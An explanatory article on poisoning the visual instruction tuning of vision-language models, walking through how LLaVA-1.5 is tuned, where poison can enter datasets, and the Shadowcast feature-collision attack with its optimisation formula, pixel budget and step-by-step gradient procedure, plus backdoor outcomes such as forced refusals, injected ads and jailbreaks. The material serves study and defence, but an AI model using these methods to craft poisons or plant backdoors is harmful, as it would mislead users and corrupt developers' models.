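# Poisoning the visual instruction tuning of vision-language models

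## How vision-language models are tuned on instructions, and where poison can enter

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a driver can photograph a dashboard and ask what the orange light means. Developers usually build a VLM by joining an existing image-recognition network to an existing language model. They then train the combination on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and the desired response. This step, called visual instruction tuning, teaches the model to behave like an assistant.

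In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Each of these examples is called a poison. The poisoned model may confuse two politicians, describe junk food as nutritious, or comply with requests it would normally refuse when a certain pattern appears in the picture.

Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model that Liu, Li and colleagues built entirely on public data and described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is old and small by the standards of late 2026, with about 7 billion parameters in the version most poisoning experiments use. But researchers still use its training recipe, as *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) did, and its simple layout makes the mechanics easy to follow.

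### One image through LLaVA-1.5

The model has three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24 by 24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide. For each of these 576 squares it outputs 1,024 numbers, giving a table of size 576 × 1024 in the notation of *X-LLaVA* (2024). These numbers, called the image's features, depend more on what the picture shows than on its exact pixel values, so two photographs of the same dog can have similar features even if very few of their pixels match.

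The connector converts image features into a form the language model can process. In LLaVA-1.5, it is a small two-layer network that turns each list of 1,024 numbers into a list of 4,096, the length the language model, Vicuna 1.5 7B, uses to represent words. (The first LLaVA used a single matrix multiplication instead.) The connector doesn't merge or drop any of the lists, so each of the 576 resulting vectors still corresponds to one patch of the image, as Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*.

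Vicuna then receives those vectors together with the vectors for the words of the instruction, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has no other access to the picture, so if someone alters an image to make its features resemble those of a different image, Vicuna has to rely on the misleading features. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this weakness.

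### A training example and the tuning loss

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the first LLaVA, includes a typical example. The photograph shows people packing luggage into a car in an underground garage. The instruction is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the response begins "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)".

Their dataset holds 158,000 such triples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that call for reasoning. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the responses from existing captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, without seeing the photographs. It had a few hand-written examples to imitate.

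Tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that the desired response becomes more probable. For an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}(I,x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

Here $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$ is the probability the model gives the correct next token, given the image, the instruction and the earlier response tokens. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset in many small steps, and only response tokens count towards the loss. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so responses to which the model gives a low probability influence tuning the most.

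The formula does not measure whether the response is true. If a training example pairs the garage photograph with the words "a red bicycle", the same procedure makes those words more probable. Experiments are needed to determine whether a few such examples can outweigh thousands of accurate ones.

### Which parts learn

LLaVA-1.5 trains in two stages. The first uses 558,000 image–caption pairs and updates only the connector. The encoder and the language model are frozen, meaning that their parameters do not change. The second stage, the instruction tuning itself, uses 665,000 examples and updates the connector and the language model, while the encoder stays frozen. Both stages together take roughly a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so researchers can tune the model again for every variant of an attack, which helps explain why poisoning researchers like it.

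A frozen encoder also helps the attacker. Anyone can download CLIP and compute the same features that the victim's language model will receive during and after tuning. If the developer trains the encoder too, its features change, and an image crafted against the original encoder may lose some of its effect.

Most developers of current open models train the vision encoder along with the connector and the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a warm-up of about 67 billion tokens for the connector alone, followed by two stages of about a trillion tokens each in which all three parts train together. *Molmo2* (2026) updated every parameter from the first stage on, with a separate learning rate for each part. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), updating everything during instruction tuning is now the general recipe, though *V-GIFT* (2026) still lists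 both training the encoder and freezing it.

People who adapt a finished model to their own purposes, unlike the laboratories that build new ones, often keep the vision encoder frozen. *CUA-SWE* (2026) did so when it trained Qwen3.8-27B to do visual software work by operating a computer. Together AI, which tunes models for customers, updates only the language model by default, and its documentation describes training the encoder as more costly and rarely necessary. The choice made little difference to accuracy when *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B further in stages. The average score was 68.6% with the encoder frozen and 68.4% with it trained. Poisoning experiments with a frozen encoder therefore seem fairly representative of this downstream tuning, but less so of how laboratories make new VLMs today.

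### What the attacker wants and controls

Some poisoning attacks work on ordinary inputs. The attacker picks an original concept, which the image shows, and a destination concept, which the attacker wants the model to report instead. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, these were Donald Trump and Joe Biden. After a successful attack, anyone who uploads a normal photograph of Trump may get an answer about Biden.

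A backdoor, by contrast, changes the model's behavior only when a trigger appears, so routine testing is unlikely to reveal it. The trigger can be a patch in the image, a phrase in the instruction, or both together. The literature uses the term loosely. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on VLMs, counts Shadowcast as one, although Shadowcast works without a trigger added to the image.

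Poisons also differ in how they look to a person checking the data. In a dirty-label poison, the text visibly does not match the image, as when a photograph of Trump has a caption about Biden. In a clean-label poison, the caption correctly describes a photograph of Biden, but the attacker has changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. Xu and colleagues argue that clean labels matter more in instruction tuning than in earlier training, because developers choose tuning data more carefully and can spot a mismatched pair more easily. Simple backdoors are usually dirty-label. For instance, in the poisoned subset that Rong and colleagues define, each image has an added patch and keeps its original question, but the attacker chooses the answer.

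Another difference lies in how much of the process the attacker controls. A data-level attacker can only slip examples into the dataset. A training-level attacker also controls the training procedure or the weights, and would typically publish the finished model for others to download. *BackdoorVLM* expresses the difference in one formula. Write $\mathcal{L}_c$ for the average loss on clean examples and $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the average loss on poisoned ones:

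$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_b$$

A data-level attacker has to accept the developer's own loss for both terms, with $\lambda = 1$. An attacker who controls training can raise $\lambda$, or write a special loss that plants the backdoor while protecting normal performance. Of the ten published attacks that the benchmark compares, six are data-level and four are training-level. Data-level attacks concern developers who gather data, while training-level attacks concern anyone who uses weights from a stranger, so a success rate for one group should not be used as a measure of the other.

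In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) sort attacks by the attacker's access to the target model into white-box (full access), gray-box (partial) and black-box (none). The gray-box form of Shadowcast needs only the target's vision encoder. The black-box form makes the poisons with a different open model and relies on them also working on the target. Training-time poisoning is the least studied of the survey's four families of attack, with 11 of the 65 works whose experiments the survey tabulates.

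### Where the data comes from

An attacker with no inside access needs a route into the dataset, and instruction data offers several.

One place poison can enter is the open web. Qwen3-VL's image–caption pairs came from web sources, and a specialised model then rewrote the captions. Rewriting may remove a false caption, but the rewriting model also takes the original text as input, and the image itself stays in the dataset. These pairs are used before instruction tuning, but they shape the same model. Where a dataset lists pictures only by their web addresses, whoever controls an address can swap the picture later.

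Poison can also enter through shared datasets. The 665,000 tuning examples of LLaVA-1.5 come from ten sources, including 83,000 from the question-answering set VQAv2, 86,000 from Visual Genome (images with labelled regions), and 40,000 text conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared. Newer mixtures are far larger and reuse one another. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reused its predecessor's instruction set of about 22 million samples unchanged and added about 24 million from FineVision, another public collection. Poison in one popular set can therefore reach models whose developers never dealt with its source.

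Paid annotators and crowdworkers also contribute. For *Molmo2*, annotators wrote the questions for 140,000 question–answer pairs about videos and accepted or corrected answers that a language model had drafted. A dishonest annotator would have direct control over the text but less over the choice of images.

Finally, poison can enter through fine-tuning as a service, in which a provider tunes its model on files that a customer uploads. Together AI accepts up to ten images per training example, and Google Cloud's *Image tuning* guide explains how to tune Gemini, Google's proprietary model, on a customer's own images and texts. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide covers a similar service, which the company is winding down and has closed to new users. The customer may be the attacker, or may have bought or crowdsourced a dataset that someone else tampered with. Rong and colleagues note that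 the provider has little control over such data. They add that the attacker usually cannot see the provider's model, so simple patches suit the attack better than perturbations computed from the model's parameters.

These are points where poison could enter, not recorded incidents. Xu and colleagues, Rong and colleagues and *BackdoorVLM* all planted the poison themselves, in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

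### Measuring an attack

The poison rate is the share of the tuning data that is poisoned. Xu and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image–text pairs and report strong effects from as few as 50 added poisons, a rate of about 1.4%. In the full LLaVA-1.5 mixture of 665,000 examples, 50 added poisons would be only 0.0075% of the data, and an attacker would need some 9,500 to reach 1.4%. A rate given without the number of poisons can therefore mislead in either direction, and an experiment on a few thousand examples cannot show by itself whether the strength of the attack depends on the rate or the number.

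The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a poisoned model names Biden in 150 of 200 new photographs of Trump, the ASR is 75%. If an unpoisoned model makes the same mistake on 6 of the 200, or 3%, the poison accounts for only 72 percentage points. For backdoors, the natural comparison is the ASR with and without the trigger. These comparisons matter most when models already misbehave. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests in *BackdoorVLM*'s test before anyone had tuned a backdoor into it.

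Utility is how well the model still does ordinary tasks. Attackers want it to stay close to normal, because a model that performs badly would soon draw attention. *BackdoorVLM* measures utility with question-answering accuracy on VQAv2 and with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote. Its baseline is the model before any further tuning, so the differences include the effects of tuning as well as those of the poison. With backdoors in place, LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 76.7 to about 75.2 on VQAv2, but its CIDEr score rose from 106 to about 126, probably because tuning had changed the style of its captions. Isolating the poison's effect requires a comparison with a second model, tuned on the same data with the poisons left out.

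### Five kinds of backdoor behaviour

*BackdoorVLM* classifies harms by what the model does when the trigger appears. Concept substitution also occurs without a trigger, as in the Trump and Biden example.

- Targeted refusal: the model gives a fixed refusal, whatever the user asked.
- Malicious injection: it answers normally and then appends the attacker's text, such as an advertisement.
- Jailbreak: it carries out harmful requests that its safety training should make it decline.
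- Concept substitution: it takes one thing for another in an otherwise fluent answer.
- Perceptual hijack: it describes any triggered image as if it were one particular picture of the attacker's choosing.

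## How an imperceptible image change plants a false association

Shadowcast creates its clean-label poisons by feature collision. The attacker imperceptibly alters a photograph of Biden until the vision encoder gives it nearly the same features as a photograph of Trump. During tuning, the language model receives these Trump-like features together with a truthful caption about Biden.

### Where the method comes from

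*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) introduced the technique as an attack on image classifiers, which output a label instead of sentences. A common way to build a classifier is to freeze an existing network, use it as a feature extractor, and train only a final linear layer on top. That layer draws a flat boundary through feature space, for example with dogs on one side and fish on the other.

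Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target $t$, as a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary dog picture, the base $b$, and computes a poison $p$:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

$f(x)$ stands for the features of an image $x$. The term $\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2$ is small when the poison has the fish's features, $\|x-b\|_2^2$ is small when it still looks like the dog, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. Anyone labeling the poison will call it a dog, because it shows one. Training then moves the boundary to put the poison on the dog side, and the fish photograph, which never appears in the training data, usually ends up there too because its features are almost identical.

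Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times on a frozen network called InceptionV3, each time with a different target and a single poison among 1,801 training images. It succeeded every time, partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so training could always accommodate the poison. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. One poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. The attack also succeeded every time when each pixel value could change by at most 2 levels out of 255. Attacks on VLMs later adopted this kind of limit.

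An attacker who lacks the victim's feature extractor has a harder task, because two images whose features match in one network may not match in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed the requirement. Their convex-polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons, none of which has to match it. The poisons $x_p^{(1)},\dots,x_p^{(k)}$ should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

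$$\phi(x_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\,\phi(x_p^{(j)}), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j = 1,$$

where $\phi$ is the feature extractor and $x_t$ the target. In other words, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. A linear classifier assigns each label to a convex region, and a convex region contains every weighted average of its points. So any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" must label the target "ship" too.

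To test this, Zhu and colleagues added five poisoned images of ships to a training set of 500 small images and tried to make the trained network classify a picture of a frog as a ship. They repeated this for 50 frog pictures in separate attacks. The polytope attack succeeded on about half the frogs or more for most victim networks, while plain feature collision never succeeded on more than half. Collision also tended to leave visible traces of the target in the poison, such as a fish's tail in a picture of a hook. *Bullseye Polytope*, a faster successor from 2020, improved on these success rates for some victim models.

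The geometric guarantee holds only for linear classifiers. A language model that writes sentences is not a linear classifier, so evidence that the attack works on VLMs has to come from experiments.

### Shadowcast's image step

Xu and colleagues name both classifier attacks as the inspiration for Shadowcast, but their formula is the plain collision with a hard limit on pixel changes:

$$\min_{x_p} \; \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

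The symbols have the following meanings.

- $x_d$ is an unaltered image of the destination concept, here a photograph of Biden.
- $x_o$ is an image of the original concept, here a photograph of Trump.
- $x_p$ is the poison image that the attacker is computing.
- $F$ is the vision encoder, so $F(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$.
- $\|\cdot\|_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them up and take the root.
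- $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change.

The attack uses $\epsilon = 8/255$, so on the usual 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 120 in the Biden photograph can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

No formula gives the best $x_p$ directly, so the attacker searches for it with projected gradient descent. The search starts at or near the Biden photograph and repeats four steps:

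1. Run the current image through the encoder and measure how far its features are from those of the Trump photograph.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would increase or reduce that distance.
3. Move the pixel values a small step in the direction that reduces the distance.
4. If any value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the Biden photograph, set it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".

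Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds per image, with a step size of 0.2/255 for the first 1,000 and 0.1/255 after that. At the larger step size, a pixel value can reach the maximum allowed change in 40 steps, so nearly all of the rounds serve to find a better combination of changes within that limit. Each image took 86 seconds on average on a single Nvidia A4000, a workstation graphics card. Fifty images, enough for strong effects in their experiments, would take about 72 minutes.

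The attacker can compute the images without running the 7-billion-parameter language model because the formula contains only the encoder. For each attack, Xu and colleagues collected about 200 images of each concept and paired them at random, so different poisons imitate different photographs of Trump. In a separate step, one model describes the Biden photograph and another rewrites the description as a caption that stresses his name.

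Xu and colleagues describe the poisons as visually indistinguishable from the originals and print examples, but their human raters judged the tuned model's answers, not the poison images. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, used the same budget for a different attack and measured a root-mean-square change of about 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 5 levels out of 255. A change of that size is easy to miss in a detailed photograph, though it may show up as faint texture in smooth areas such as sky.

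### Why such small changes are enough

Changes this small can make one man's photograph resemble another's to a network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this happens because an image has a great many pixel values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up.

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a single feature is just a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w^\top x$, where $x$ lists the $n$ pixel values and $w$ their weights. The attacker raises every pixel value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every one with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. No change works against another, and the feature grows by

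$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. An image for LLaVA-1.5 has $336 \times 336 \times 3 = 338{,}688$ pixel values. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and weights of average size 0.01, the feature shifts by about 106.

Random noise of the same strength has far less effect, which is why camera noise doesn't make a model misidentify one politician as another. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected effect of random noise on such a sum is zero, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight in the toy example has size 0.01 and each pixel value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the typical shift is about 0.18, nearly 600 times smaller than the attacker's.

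The toy example does not specify how much the feature normally varies between photographs, so 106 alone is not a measure of harm. Real encoders are also not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account on image classifiers and found that the networks behaved less linearly along adversarial directions than along random ones, which contradicts a basic assumption of the account. The way small changes add up still explains why a high-dimensional image gives an attacker so much room to shift a feature, but not exactly how an encoder such as CLIP responds.

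The attacker also has to shift many features at once. LLaVA-1.5 passes $576 \times 1{,}024 = 589{,}824$ numbers to its connector, more than the image has pixel values, so a perfect match is unlikely. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) searched for a single perturbation, again within 8/255, that would make the unmodified CLIP encoder's features for any image resemble those for one chosen picture. The perturbation raised the average cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of features point the same way, from 0.29 to only 0.56. Shadowcast's task is easier because it computes a separate perturbation for each image.

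### From matching features to a false answer

The people who later use the model upload ordinary photographs, so the false association has to carry over from the altered image to unaltered ones.

With a frozen encoder, an image affects the answer only through its features. Write $t_d$ for the truthful text about the Biden photograph, $q$ for the instruction, and $\theta$ for the parameters that tuning can change. If the collision is good, then

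$$-\log p_\theta(t_d \mid F(x_p), q) \;\approx\; -\log p_\theta(t_d \mid F(x_o), q).$$

The left side is the loss for the pair that the developer trains on, a slightly altered Biden photograph with a caption about Biden. The right side is the loss for a pair that any reviewer would reject, an unaltered Trump photograph with the same caption. Training lowers the left side, which also lowers the right. The attacker has in effect added a dirty-label poison that looks like a clean-label one.

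The size of the loss also helps the attacker, since improbable tokens influence tuning the most. The name "Biden" is probable for an unaltered photograph of Biden, but improbable when the image's features resemble Trump's. With the perturbation, a caption that would have barely changed the model's parameters changes them substantially. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, those parameters belonged to the language model, which they tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

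*Poison Frogs* aimed at one image at a time, but Shadowcast has to work on photographs of Trump that the attacker has never seen, as well as the ones the attacker imitated. It relies on different pictures of the same person having similar features, so that a few dozen poisons cover the region of feature space where new pictures will fall.

An independent rerun supports this account. Liu and Zhang applied Shadowcast to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using a caption about a cat as the false description. When they built the poisons to imitate randomly chosen photographs, the tuned model gave the false description for only 3.4% of test images. When all the imitated photographs showed golden retrievers, it did so for 86% of new golden retriever pictures and for 1.3% of images that should not have triggered it. The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost the same results, 3.5% and 88%. The poison seems to attach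 a description to one compact region of feature space, and random photographs do not form such a region.

The captions alone might also have an effect, since fifty extra texts about Biden could make a model more likely to name him. Training on the same examples without the perturbations would test this. Jian and Yang ran such controls for their own attack, which also uses truthful text and altered images, and found that the crafted perturbations caused nearly all of the effect. Without them, three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave the false answer for at most 0.5% of test images. When random noise of the same strength replaced them, a fourth model gave the false answer for at most 2.5%.

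### What happens when the encoder changes

The approximation above holds because $F$ stays the same. If the developer also trains the encoder, training can instead lower the loss by adjusting the encoder so that the altered photograph gets Biden's features again. The caption then matches those features, and the language model has no false association to learn.

Shafahi and colleagues observed this in a small classifier. They trained every layer on data containing one poison, a picture of a frog with the features of an airplane. The early layers changed, the poison's features became similar to those of other frogs again, and the classifier still labeled the airplane correctly. The final decision boundary hardly moved, whereas it had rotated by 23 degrees when the feature extractor was frozen.

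More poisons could overcome this. With 50 poisons, each made from a different base image and overlaid with a copy of the target at 30% opacity, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. This time training moved the target's features towards the poisons, so the false association formed inside the feature extractor. But the overlay is a much larger change than 8/255 and is visible in some of the images. The attack was not reliable without the overlay or without the variety of base images.

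Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. When the victim trained all layers, polytope poisons computed for the last layer's features almost never worked. Poisons computed for several layers at once succeeded more than 60% of the time on network designs the attacker had also used to craft them. They seldom worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the attacker's. These were all small networks that sorted tiny images into ten classes, so the percentages are weak evidence about VLMs, but the mechanism should apply to any encoder updated during training.

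There is less evidence for VLMs. Jian and Yang's test on Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2025 model, is the clearest warning against assuming that collision always works. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which follows instruction tuning and shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. Their own attack, gradient alignment, chooses pixel changes so that training on the poison pushes the model's parameters in a direction that makes the false answer more likely, instead of trying to match features.

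| False answer | Poison rate (approx. number) | Random noise | Feature collision | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% (246 pairs) | 2.5% | 12.5% | 79.8% |
| Red car is blue | 5% (614 pairs) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 66.5% |
| Red traffic light is green | 2% (246 pairs) | 1.0% | 2.2% | 98.0% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Feature collision barely beat random noise on the two color tasks, although it used the victim's own encoder. Jian and Yang suggest this is because answers in preference training carry finer meanings than classification labels do. That can't be the whole explanation, because Shadowcast succeeds with free-form answers too. Jian and Yang's training also differed from Xu and colleagues' in other ways, including a peak learning rate ten times lower. They list the kinds of layers they tuned but don't say whether the encoder was frozen, so the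 result doesn't show how a changing encoder affects the attack. Still, it shows that feature collision can work in instruction tuning and fail under another training method.

The developer may also have chosen a different encoder from the attacker's at the start. Xu and colleagues found Shadowcast generally weaker, though still effective, when they crafted the poisons on a different VLM. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) go further in *DP^2-VL*, arguing that perturbations computed one image at a time do not withstand fine-tuning. However, they alter private photos to prevent a model from learning an association, whereas Shadowcast aims to create one.

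The original argument still matters wherever the encoder stays frozen. Liu and Zhang note that many developers freeze it to avoid degrading it. Freezing also saves memory. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small model for cybersecurity images, kept its encoder frozen by default partly because this halved the memory needed for intermediate results. In security research, *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained only the connector in most of its experiments, which included versions of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The weakness also exists outside VLMs. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) used feature collision against the frozen encoders inside reward models, which score pictures during the training of image generators.

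Some developers instead freeze everything except the image encoder, as one method compared in *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) does. The language model then cannot learn anything false, but the encoder still could, if enough poisons moved its features for photographs of Trump towards those for Biden. Between these extremes, the attack's success probably depends largely on how much training changes the encoder. A short tuning run with a low learning rate may leave its features almost the same as those the attacker used, while training on trillions of tokens may change them more. None of these experiments tested this directly by tuning one VLM twice on the same poisoned data, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, and comparing the success rates.

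## Teaching a model false identities and persuasive misinformation

Shadowcast alters pixels to control which photographs the poison will affect, and uses the caption to control the text the model will later generate about them. The caption must mention Biden for the model to learn to name him, but it must also fit the photograph it accompanies, because anyone checking the data would notice a mismatch.

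### Writing the caption

Xu and colleagues produce each caption in two steps. First, LLaVA-1.5 describes the unaltered photograph of the destination concept in detail. Then OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrases the description to stress that concept. For photographs of Biden, the instruction is just to mention "Joe Biden". For photographs of healthy meals, GPT-3.5-turbo has to use the words "healthy food", explain why the food is healthy, and mention protein, vitamins, fiber and the like where appropriate.

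The paraphrase matters because a plain description can omit the concept the model is meant to learn. LLaVA-1.5 might list the vegetables on a plate without mentioning health, and a model tuned on that caption would learn little about healthiness. One paraphrased caption describes a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table, with a sandwich, a cup and a bottle nearby, and praises the vegetables as sources of fiber, vitamins and essential amino acids. The nutritional praise may be overstated, but the caption matches the photograph.

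The captions stay truthful mainly because the attacker starts with genuine pictures of the destination concept. Xu and colleagues gathered more than 500 images per concept from Google's image search, using terms such as "diet food" and "low fuel light", and sorted them by hand. A person has therefore confirmed that a photograph shows Biden before GPT-3.5-turbo inserts his name. GPT-3.5-turbo works only from LLaVA-1.5's written description of the picture, so any mistake in that description can end up in the caption. Some captions are odd, such as one that puts Biden in military uniform with a sword and compares him to Napoleon.

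### Four false answers

The experiments cover two kinds of attack. In a label attack, the destination concept is the short name of something, such as a person or a warning light. In a persuasion attack, it is a claim that the model's output has to support in several sentences.

| Attack | Test photographs show | Answer the attacker wants | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? |
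| Label | A check engine light | A low fuel light | What does this warning light mean? |
| Persuasion | Hamburgers and fries | Healthy, nutritious food | Is the food in the image healthy? |
| Persuasion | Children playing video games | An activity that is good for physical health | Is this activity good for physical health? |

For the last task, the poison images show children playing sports. One caption describes a soccer game as excellent for the children's health and adds that they are focused and having a blast. GPT-3.5-turbo was instructed to mention the children's focus and enjoyment, which would fit children playing video games equally well.

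Xu and colleagues used LoRA to tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 detailed image descriptions from the public cc-sbu-align dataset, plus between 5 and 200 poisons. They trained for one pass over the data in batches of 128 examples, which is only about 28 updates. With 50 poisons, the average batch contained fewer than two. For each task, they asked the test question about 200 photographs of the original concept that were not used to make the poisons.

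### Results for names and warning lights

A label attack counts as successful when the answer names the destination concept and not the original one. With 30 poisons, or about 0.9% of the data, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of test photographs. With more than 50, it succeeded on over 95% of the Trump photographs and over 80% of the engine-light photographs.

The wrong answers closely follow the poison captions. One caption begins by naming "the current U.S. President Joe Biden", which was true in 2024, and puts him in a suit and tie. After tuning with 100 poisons, the model gave the same word-for-word description of Biden for two different photographs of Trump. The engine-light answers include more of what is in the picture. When shown an orange "CHECK" sign, the poisoned model called it an orange low fuel light and said the car needed refueling soon. A driver who believed this might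 fill the tank and keep driving with a faulty engine.

The poison captions are descriptions, but the test prompts are questions, so the false association had to carry over from one to the other. Xu and colleagues also tried three wordings of the question for each task, none of which had appeared in the tuning data, and the attack remained effective with all of them.

Xu and colleagues found that poisoning barely changed LLaVA-1.5's ordinary performance. The poisoned models scored about 56 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about images, and just under 60 on GQA, which tests reasoning about everyday scenes. The unpoisoned model scored similarly on both. Neither benchmark is designed to test the poisoned concepts, so a developer who relied on such scores would have no reason to suspect the model.

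They repeated all four tasks on MiniGPT-v2, another 7-billion-parameter VLM, which they trained for two passes instead of one. The attack's success rate exceeded 50% with about 50 poisoned samples.

### When the false answer is an argument

A model can describe food as healthy in many ways, so searching for a name is not enough to score a persuasion attack. Xu and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5-turbo each question and answer, without the photograph, and asked for a yes or no on whether the exchange mentions that the food is healthy, or that the activity benefits physical health.

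The bar for success is fairly low. In one example, the model's answer is that video games can improve hand–eye coordination and reflexes and can be a fun way to exercise, followed by advice to balance screen time with other physical activity. The answer counts as a success even though a cautious doctor could have given the same advice.

In the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 tuned only on clean data already described the activity as good for physical health in about half of the test images, so the poison can raise that rate by at most about 50 percentage points. Xu and colleagues take the attack's result on this task as evidence that Shadowcast also works on topics where the model starts out neutral. But a model whose answers vary between images may be inconsistent rather than neutral. Some of the variation may also come from the images themselves, since the search terms for them included "child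 digital device" and "kids screen" as well as "kids playing video games".

The junk-food task gives clearer examples of change. The clean model described a hamburger with fries as unhealthy, citing the calories, fat and sodium. After tuning with 100 poisons, the model described the food as healthy because it consisted of fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. It described another burger as containing broccoli and a protein-rich meat such as chicken or beef.

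In these answers, the model seems to describe a different meal and give a reasonable opinion of it, rather than make a case for hamburgers. This is expected, because the poison captions tie both the list of vegetables and the verdict to burger-like features. Visible details help the attacker by making a caption look truthful during a data check, but they can later appear in answers about food that lacks those ingredients.

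### Changed answers and changed minds

Xu and colleagues recruited 11 people to rate answers from the clean model and from models tuned with 50 and 100 poisons. For each persuasion task and each model, three people rated 30 answers each, for a total of 270 answers per task. They judged whether each answer expressed the attacker's concept, and rated its coherence and its relevance to the image on a scale from 1 to 5.

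People and GPT-3.5-turbo agreed 99% of the time on whether an answer expressed the concept, so the automatic success rates are a reliable measure of how often answers did. The answers stayed coherent after poisoning and mostly stayed relevant, with a small drop in relevance on the junk-food task. The vegetables the model invented probably explain at least part of that drop, since the raters had to check whether everything in the answer matched the image.

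The ratings are weaker evidence about persuasion, because the scale favors well-developed text whether or not it is true. Xu and colleagues told the raters to ignore whether an answer was correct about the target concept. In the instructions' worked example, a detailed false answer about healthy food gets a 5 for coherence because its reasoning is convincing, while the short answer that hamburgers are not healthy gets only a 3 because it gives no explanation. (The question printed above these answers is about physical activity, apparently by mistake.)

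The raters also knew from the survey's title that it concerned poisoned models, and every item showed them the concept the attacker wanted to promote. A test of persuasion would need people who didn't know this. It could ask them how healthy a meal is, show them an answer from either the clean or the poisoned model, and then ask again. Comparing how much the two groups' ratings changed would measure the effect on belief. Xu and colleagues measured an earlier step, whether the model produces fluent text that supports the false claim.

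Such text is probably most likely to mislead readers who can't check it. Most people would notice if a model identified Trump as Biden, and someone holding a burger can see that there is no broccoli in it. An error would be much harder to notice for a driver asking about an unfamiliar warning light or a blind person asking what is in a photograph. For them, a short wrong label could do more harm than a paragraph of argument, although Xu and colleagues present the persuasion attack as more insidious.

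### A benchmark that measured zero

*BackdoorVLM*, by contrast, reports that Shadowcast succeeded on 0.0% of test inputs with both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer open model. The attack was supposed to make the models say "banana" when a question concerned a car.

*BackdoorVLM*'s explanation is that Shadowcast was designed to swap concepts within similar domains, and that cars and bananas are too far apart. This fits the original tasks well. Trump and Biden are both American politicians, the two warning lights both appear on dashboards, and the other two pairs stay within food and children's activities, respectively. But the benchmark did not test a pair of similar concepts for comparison, and its experiment differed from the original in many other ways.

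| | Xu and colleagues | *BackdoorVLM*, on LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Four pairs, each within one domain | Car to banana |
| Clean data | 3,500 image descriptions | 20,000 captions, questions and dialogues |
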